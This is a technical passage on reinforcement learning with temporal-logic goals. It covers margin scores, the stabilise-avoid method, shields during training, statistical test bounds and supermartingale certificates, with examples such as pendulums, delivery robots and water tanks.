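| GenZ-LTL, simplified observations | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DeepLTL | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| LTL2Action | 0.90 | 0.02 |

GenZ-LTL leads here because a hand-written function reduces each observation to what the agent should reach and what it should avoid. With full observations, GenZ-LTL scores 0.85 on the second formula, below GCRL-LTL. Such a function is not always available, and Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate could not use one in Warehouse.

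Methods without this function got worse as the number of propositions grew. In tests with a robot arm and coloured target spheres, StructLTL was the strongest of these methods with up to 9 colours. Its success rate dropped sharply with more colours, even though the test formulas stayed the same. An agent that has to settle in one of a dozen places may therefore be much harder to train than one that has only four to choose from.

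### Scoring a run by its margin

The methods so far mostly use yes-or-no labels. A designer can instead use a margin m(s), a number that is positive when p holds and grows as the state moves further from violating p. For a pendulum that counts as up within 0.1 radians of vertical, the margin could be 0.1 − |θ|, where θ is the angle from vertical.

Each formula then gives a run a score:

- G p scores the lowest margin over the run.
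- F G p scores the limit inferior of the margin. To find it, take the lowest margin from step t onward and see what value this approaches as t grows.
- G F p scores the limit superior, which uses the highest margin in the same way.

Dropping any finite number of steps does not change the limit inferior. Early failures therefore do not affect the score for F G p, just as they do not affect whether F G p is true.

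| Behaviour of the pendulum | G p | F G p | G F p |
|---|---|---|---|
| hangs at first, then balances at 0.02 radians | −3.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| hangs at first, then leans at 0.09 radians forever | −3.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| alternates between 0.02 and 0.12 radians forever | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

A run satisfies F G p if its score for that formula is positive and violates it if the score is negative. A score of exactly 0 doesn't determine whether the run satisfies the formula. The score is 0, for example, when the margin stays positive but shrinks toward 0, and also when the margin alternates between 0.05 and 0.

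Unlike labels, margins distinguish a well-balanced pendulum from one at the edge of its band, and a near miss from a complete failure. But averaging the score over many runs can rank the wrong policy higher. Suppose one policy always settles with a margin of 0.01, while another settles with a margin of 0.09 in 95% of runs and scores −1 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.0355, although it satisfies F G p less often.

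Margins can also be poor rewards for a learning agent. Shah and colleagues point out that a single score for a whole run doesn't show which actions were responsible for it. They tested two earlier margin-based reward methods in two environments, and neither method produced any accepting visits. CyclER did better there by using the change in margin from one step to the next as a reward for approaching the next transition.

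### Why F G p needs two steps

The scores for G p and F G p call for different calculations. Take a finite environment without randomness, and let V(s) be the best score the agent can achieve from state s. For G p,

V(s) = min(m(s), the highest V(s′) among the possible next states s′).

A program can solve this by starting with V = m and applying the rule repeatedly. For F G p, the current step has no effect on the score, so the rule becomes

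V(s) = the highest V(s′) among the possible next states s′.

This rule doesn't determine the scores by itself, because it also holds if V is the same arbitrary number in every state. The scores can be computed in two steps. The first step finds the best score for G p from every state. The second finds the best score for F G p from s, which is the highest of these among the states that the agent can reach from s. The agent should therefore go where it can hold the best margin and stay there. This is the same idea as reaching W, the set of states from which the agent can keep p true.

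### The stabilise-avoid method

Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, develop a two-step method of this kind for machines that move in continuous time. They treat control as a game between the controller and a disturbance that opposes it within fixed limits. The controller must never violate a safety constraint, and it must make the machine converge to a set inside the target where the machine can remain. If that set lies well inside the target, meeting both requirements guarantees F G target ∧ G safe.

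One part of the method scores a run by its largest distance from a chosen point, which is a G-type score with the sign reversed. This identifies the smallest set around the point within which the controller can keep the system under every allowed disturbance.

To make the machine converge to this set, Li and colleagues multiply the excess distance at time t by e^(θt), where θ is positive. The largest value stays finite only if the excess shrinks at least as fast as e^(−θt). This condition is stricter than F G p. A machine whose distance shrinks like 1/(1 + t) eventually stays inside any band around the set, but converges too slowly to pass this test.

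The other part deals with reaching the target safely. For each time t, it takes the worse of the signed distance to the target at t and the worst safety value up to t. The first is negative inside the target, and the second is negative if safety has held so far. The score is the best result over all t. Li and colleagues discount both numbers by how late they occur, which lets a standard iterative calculation converge from any starting guess.

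The discount factor is less of a problem here than in the reward schemes, where it had to exceed an unknown threshold. Multiplying a number by a positive factor never changes its sign, and only the sign determines whether the controller can succeed, so the same states count as successful at every discount factor.

Discounting can still make the score less precise. Li and colleagues prove that the score varies smoothly if the discount rate is higher than a number that measures how sensitive the machine's motion is to its state. If that number is 1 per second, a discount rate above it means that a target that takes 10 seconds to reach contributes less than 0.00005 of its undiscounted value. A small numerical error could then give the score the wrong sign.

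The method was demonstrated on a Dubins car, a simple vehicle model with two coordinates for position and one for heading. In its standard form, the car drives forward at constant speed and can only steer. It cannot stop, so it can stay near a point only by circling. This shows why the method looks for a small set of states to stay in rather than a single resting state.

### Automata and margins compared

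The automaton methods maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, while Li and colleagues require success against every allowed disturbance. In the earlier two-route example, an agent that chose route L satisfied the formula with probability 0.8. A worst-case method would reject both routes, because even route L can lead to the unsafe state. Rejecting every option may be appropriate for an aircraft, but it does not help a designer who must choose between imperfect ones.

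Neither approach helps much if the noise is unbounded. Margins do not break the earlier tie between pendulum controllers that all keep falling. If each fall ends with the pendulum hanging, every controller has a limit inferior of −3.04, however rarely it falls.

Learning is better suited than grid calculations to systems with many variables. Li and colleagues compute their scores numerically from known equations of motion rather than learning from experience. With 100 grid points for each of the car's three variables, they would have to cover a million states. The four-legged robot in the simulator experiments has 37 variables, which would require 10⁷⁴ grid points. Other researchers have trained neural networks on similar problems to handle more variables, but Li and colleagues object that two of these methods provide no way to verify that the machine will stay safe and remain in the target.

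The approaches also differ in what the designer has to provide:

| Approach | What the designer provides | Formulas covered |
|---|---|---|
| automaton with ordinary rewards | correct labels, and an environment to practise in | any LTL formula |
| automaton with a differentiable simulator | a smooth function for each label, and a simulator that computes gradients | any LTL formula |
| stabilise-avoid method | functions for the target and the constraint, the equations of motion and limits on the disturbance | reach a target and stay, while always avoiding something |

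To combine margins, the designer has to decide how to compare their units. A pendulum on a cart may have an angle margin of at most 0.1 radians and a rail margin of up to 2 metres. If the designer scores each state by the smaller of the two, the angle determines the score until the cart is within 0.1 metres of the end of the rail, which may be too late to brake. Dividing each margin by its largest possible value makes the rail affect the score earlier, but the designer still has to decide how many centimetres of rail should count the same as one degree of tilt.

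## Safety during training and checks on the trained policy

An agent can violate p thousands of times during training and still finish with a policy that satisfies G p, because the objective concerns only the finished policy and the agent learns by trial and error. A common rule is to pick a random action with probability ε at each step and the best-known action otherwise. Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase has five actions, one of which takes it over the edge. With ε = 0.1, it picks that action by chance on 2% of its steps there. In a simulator the robot can be reset after each fall, but a real robot may be destroyed.

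Safety violations can continue after the reward levels off. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to avoid slipping into lava. Without protection, it reached a reasonable reward but violated the safety requirement throughout training.

### How a shield keeps G p during training

A shield is a filter that blocks actions from which a violation could no longer be prevented. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning. The designer builds the shield before training:

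1. Translate the safety formula into an automaton. Write a second automaton, the abstraction, that describes how the environment might respond to each action. It needs no probabilities and can leave out most details.
2. Run the two side by side and find the states from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the environment does within the abstraction. This is the same kind of calculation as the one for W, the set of states from which the agent can keep p true.
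3. At each step, allow only actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. After each switch, the valve has to keep its setting for three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the agent can reopen it, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4. The agent is free to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the designer doesn't know.

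In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels without hitting a wall. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. This can be enough because the car can make a quarter turn in 12 steps while moving forward only about 23 pixels. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

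A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. With replacement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training. Testing the policy without the shield then means testing a different system from the one in use.

The main drawback, as they acknowledge, is that the designer needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The guarantee no longer holds if the environment does something the model rules out.

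### Shields for environments with random slips

Sometimes no useful action is certain to be safe. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a frozen lake with holes, where the agent slips sideways or backwards on 5% of its moves. A shield helped the agent reach its goal, whereas an unshielded agent stayed near the start. But complete safety was impossible even with the shield.

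A probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next h steps with a high enough probability. Calculating that probability normally requires the transition probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows only which transitions are possible. Its method estimates the transition probabilities during training and updates the shield as the estimates improve.

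Early in training, the estimated probability that an action leads to an unsafe state is a wide range, and the designer has to decide how the shield uses it. Suppose the range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent collects no data that would narrow the range. An optimistic shield allows the action, even though the true probability may exceed 20%.

The horizon h can also give misleading results. In the two-route example, a shield that looks 20 steps ahead and requires a safety probability of 0.81 would block route L (0.80) and allow route R (0.83), even though R is certain to fail eventually.

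### Why the same filter cannot enforce F G p

A shield for G p works because every preventable violation has a last moment when the agent could have prevented it. A violation of F G p may have no such moment. If a pendulum can always swing back up, no action makes F G up impossible to satisfy, so a shield for F G up would never block an action, and the agent could leave the pendulum hanging forever.

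A strict shield would forbid the delivery robot from parking, because parking is the only action that can lead to the ditch, where F G p can no longer be satisfied. But parking is also the only way to reach the bay, so the shielded robot would roll forever and satisfy F G p with probability 0.

One remedy is to add a deadline, because "up at step 500 and at every later step" is a safety property, which a shield can enforce. Let d(s) be the worst-case number of steps the agent needs to reach W from state s. With k steps left, the shield allows an action only if every possible next state s′ has d(s′) ≤ k − 1. Once the agent is in W, the shield allows only actions that keep it there. This method fails if chance can delay the agent indefinitely, because d(s) is then infinite.

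The designer can instead use a measure of progress, a number that must keep falling until the agent reaches its target. The stabilise-avoid method of Li and colleagues produces one. Outside the set where the agent can stay, the controller can always make this number fall at a rate of at least θ times its current value, even under the worst allowed disturbance. A filter could allow only actions that make it fall at least this fast. With θ = 0.5 per second, a value of 8 would drop below 0.1 within 9 seconds.

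Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, build a shield that handles any LTL formula and works on an already trained policy. The shield raises the probability of actions that make progress, rather than blocking other actions outright whenever progress is due. The designer can change how strongly it does this while the system runs, for example when a robot's battery gets low. The method needs to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Because the shield is applied after training, it does not protect the agent during learning.

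### What a clean test record shows

If each run of a policy fails with probability q, 300 independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)³⁰⁰. For q = 0.01 this is 0.049. A designer who sees 300 runs without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The bound is roughly 3/n for n runs without a failure, so 30 runs give 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%. With one failure in 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

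The calculation assumes that the test runs start in the same range of situations as real runs, and that the designer did not use the test runs to choose the policy. Suppose the designer tests 20 saved versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and keeps any that passes all 300 runs. The chance that at least one passes is 63%.

The bound also applies only to runs of the tested length. A pendulum that falls with probability one in a million at each step has an 86% chance of staying up through all 300 runs of 500 steps, but at 50 steps per second it would fall about four times a day.

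No statistical method can remove this limit without further assumptions. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, derive confidence bounds for a policy that must work on new tasks, such as pendulums of different weights. For infinite runs, they require a score that later steps cannot lower, and show that arbitrary scores cannot be certified without this condition. F p meets the condition. G p and F G p do not, so the only safe lower bound for either of them after any finite run is 0. The designer can still use the method for a finite requirement, such as "up from step 200 to step 1,000".

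### Testing "eventually always"

A pass or fail result from a finite run is weak evidence about F G p, because the run can pass just by ending while p holds. The time of the last violation and the length of the unbroken stretch of p after it are more informative. The designer should report both for several run lengths.

The three policies here are invented. Policy A violates p until step 119 and never again, policy B violates it at every 400th step, and policy C violates it at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling forever. Each cell gives the last violation, then the final stretch.

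| Run length | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 119, then 880 | 800, then 199 | 512, then 487 |
| 10,000 | 119, then 9,880 | 9,600, then 399 | 8,192, then 1,807 |
| 100,000 | 119, then 99,880 | 99,600, then 399 | 65,536, then 34,463 |

Only policy A satisfies F G p, but all three policies satisfy p at the last step of every test. Policy B's failure can be detected because its final stretch of steps satisfying p stops growing as the run gets longer. Policy C's failure is harder to detect because its final stretch keeps growing, reaching 34,463 steps. The warning sign is that its last violation moves later every time the run gets longer.

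In a random environment these numbers vary between runs, so the designer should look at the latest violations across all runs as well as the average. If 99 runs settle by step 150 and one is still failing at step 90,000, the average does not show how late that one run failed.

### Failures after the cut-off

A cut-off can hide a failure that is certain to happen later. Suppose an agent balances a pendulum perfectly, but its cart drifts 1 millimetre to the right per step. The rail ends 1 metre from the centre, so the cart reaches the end at step 1,000 and the pendulum falls. If episodes stop at step 500, the agent passes all 300 test runs. The 1% bound on the failure rate is correct for 500-step runs, but every 1,100-step run fails.

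Training with the same cut-off makes such faults more likely. Nothing after step 500 affects the reward, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to correct a slow drift. The designer should therefore make some test runs many times longer than the training episodes and plot the quantities that p leaves out. Here the pendulum's angle looks perfect throughout, but the cart is already half a metre off centre at step 500.

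### A certificate for G p

To cover infinite time, the designer needs a proof. A certificate is a function on states whose average change over one step implies something about the whole run. It applies to a fixed policy in an environment with known probabilities. For G p, the designer looks for a function B with these properties:

- B(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
- B(s) ≥ 1 wherever p fails.
- From any state s where p holds, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(s).

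The probability that p ever fails is then at most B(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. To see why, stop each run at its first failure or after n steps, whichever comes first. B does not rise on average before that point, so its expected value at the stop is at most B(s₀). Runs that have failed contribute at least 1 to this average and the others at least 0, so

P(p fails within n steps) ≤ B(s₀).

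The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound also holds for infinite runs. The bound is a case of Ville's inequality, which applies to non-negative quantities that do not rise on average.

For the delivery robot that parks at once, let B be 0.3 on the path, 0 in the bay and 1 in the ditch. From the path, the expected next value is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so B qualifies, and the bound of 0.3 is exact. On route R, the value b at "right" must satisfy b ≥ 0.99b + 0.01, which means b ≥ 1. The best available bound is therefore 1, which correctly gives no guarantee of safety.

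### A certificate for F G p

For F G p, the function may start at any height, but it has to fall wherever p fails. Call it C, and let ε now be a fixed positive number:

- C(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
- Where p holds, the expected value of C at the next step is at most C(s).
- Where p fails, it is at most C(s) − ε.

Each failure uses up at least ε of the starting value on average. After n steps,

expected value of C ≤ C(s₀) − ε × (expected number of failures so far).

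The left-hand side cannot be negative, so the expected number of failures is at most C(s₀)/ε for every n, and therefore over the whole infinite run. A count with a finite expected value is finite with probability 1, so p fails only finitely often and F G p holds with probability 1.

In the version of the example where the delivery robot can drive from the ditch back to the path and park again, let ε = 1 and let C be 0 in the bay, 3/7 on the path and 10/7 in the ditch. From the path, the expected next value of C is 0.3 × 10/7 = 3/7, and the return from the ditch lowers C by exactly 1. Starting from the path, the certificate therefore bounds the expected number of failures by 3/7, which is also the true average. It does not bound the time of the last failure.

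*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extends this to every LTL formula. A supermartingale is a quantity that does not rise on average. The paper uses deterministic automata whose acceptance condition consists of pairs (A, B) of state sets. For each pair, a run must visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. On average, the paper's function falls by ε in A, may rise by a limited amount in B, and does not rise elsewhere. For F G p, A contains the states where p fails and B is empty.

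This certificate proves only that F G p holds with probability 1, and it does not always exist even when that is true. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, describe a gambler who bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin. Once in debt, the gambler can borrow without limit but plays with a coin biased toward losing. With probability 1, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. But the expected number of solvent steps is infinite, so the certificate would need an infinite starting value.

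Their solution divides the problem into three parts: find regions that the system never leaves, prove that it enters one, and bound the probability that it reaches an unsafe state on the way. The same division works when the specification holds with probability below 1. On route L, a function for G ¬c shows that the probability of reaching the unsafe state is at most 0.2, and every other run enters "left" and stays there. The casino problem requires infinitely many states. In a finite MDP with a policy that depends only on the current state, the expected number of failures is finite if F G p holds with probability 1.

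### Finding certificates for learned policies

Checking a proposed certificate is easier than finding one. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy fix the certificate's shape, such as a straight line for each automaton state, and use a constraint solver to find the numbers. In one test, a room starts at 280 kelvin and has to settle within 3 kelvin of 295 despite random fluctuations, which is an F G requirement. The program found a controller and its certificate together in about 4 seconds. All 11 of their problems took under 30 seconds, but each had only one numerical variable, plus an extra bit of memory in one case.

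A neural network can represent more complicated functions and be trained to satisfy the inequalities at sampled states, but it may still violate them between the samples. A proof requires a separate program that checks every state, usually a whole region at a time.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, cite neural certificates for stability and for reaching a target, with or without avoiding danger, but report that no data-driven method yet exists for the full class of properties that includes LTL. They propose to get such certificates from reinforcement learning itself. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step once it enters a set where p holds and that it never leaves. Before it arrives, the value of a state is γ times the expected value of the next state, so the value rises on average as the agent gets closer. Subtracting the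 value from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that falls on average, as C must.

With γ = 0.99 and an agent 10 steps away, C is 9.56 and falls by at least 0.91 per step. This gives a bound of 10.5 failures, while the true number is at most 10. At 300 steps away, however, C falls by only 0.05 per step, although its values can range up to 100. A neural network would have to estimate the differences between neighbouring states more accurately than that, which may be hard.

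Tests of the idea so far have used no neural networks, only a grid of 20 by 20 cells where moves often slip sideways. For the formula F G e ∧ G ¬h, the automaton has 3 states, so the product has at most 1,200 states. The check accepted the certificate of a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 and rejected the certificate of one that satisfies it with probability 0.105.

Results for larger systems are currently weaker. In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) say that grid-based methods are usually limited to four or five variables. They trained a network on a drifting car with eight variables, including time. The network estimates the probability of safely reaching a target before a deadline, but it gives no guaranteed bound and does not cover what happens afterwards.

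Even an unproved certificate can make a test more informative. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) train a network on successful demonstrations so that its output decreases along the way to a goal and is negative in unsafe states. They count how often an agent's runs on new tasks violate this pattern. Agents with fewer violations solved more tasks, and each violation points to a state where something went wrong. The method assumes an environment without randomness, and it checks whether the agent reaches the goal but not whether it stays there.

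### When the model or the labels are wrong

A certificate is a proof about a model. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy consider a system that halves its distance from zero at each step and adds noise of at most 0.1:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + wₜ, starting at x₀ = 100.

They prove that x eventually stays between −1 and 1 forever, and that it is outside that band for only the first 7 steps. The proof is valid for their model, but suppose the model is wrong about the noise, and the real noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3. In the long run, x is then outside the band on about one step in 260, and the probability of F G p is 0.

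More data cannot fully repair this, because no finite number of trials can prove that an action never slips.

The designer can at least watch for signs that the model is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts at distance 10 from a target. Each step takes it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and 0.01 further away with probability 1/4. The distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, so it can serve as the certificate. The robot therefore spends at most 10/0.005 = 2,000 steps away from the target on average. If part of the route turns out to be a slippery hill, the certificate no longer holds there.

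Their monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the certificate. If it bets half its money each time, a slip multiplies the total by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. While slips have probability 1/4 or less, the total does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the slip probability rises to 1/2, the total typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps, and the monitor raises an alarm. It can do this long before the robot misses its target, but only for the parts of the route that the robot visits.

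Such a monitor doesn't help if the labels are wrong, and shields and tests depend on the labels too. Suppose p means "not touching a person" and the contact sensor misses one touch in ten at random. A recorded failure rate of at most 1% then means a true rate of at most about 1.1%. But if the sensor never responds to a light touch on the robot's left side, the agent can touch people lightly on that side in every run and still pass 300 tests. The shield would allow those touches, and a certificate based on the same labels would count them as safe. The designer can find such an error only by comparing the labels with an independent record, such as video of the same runs.
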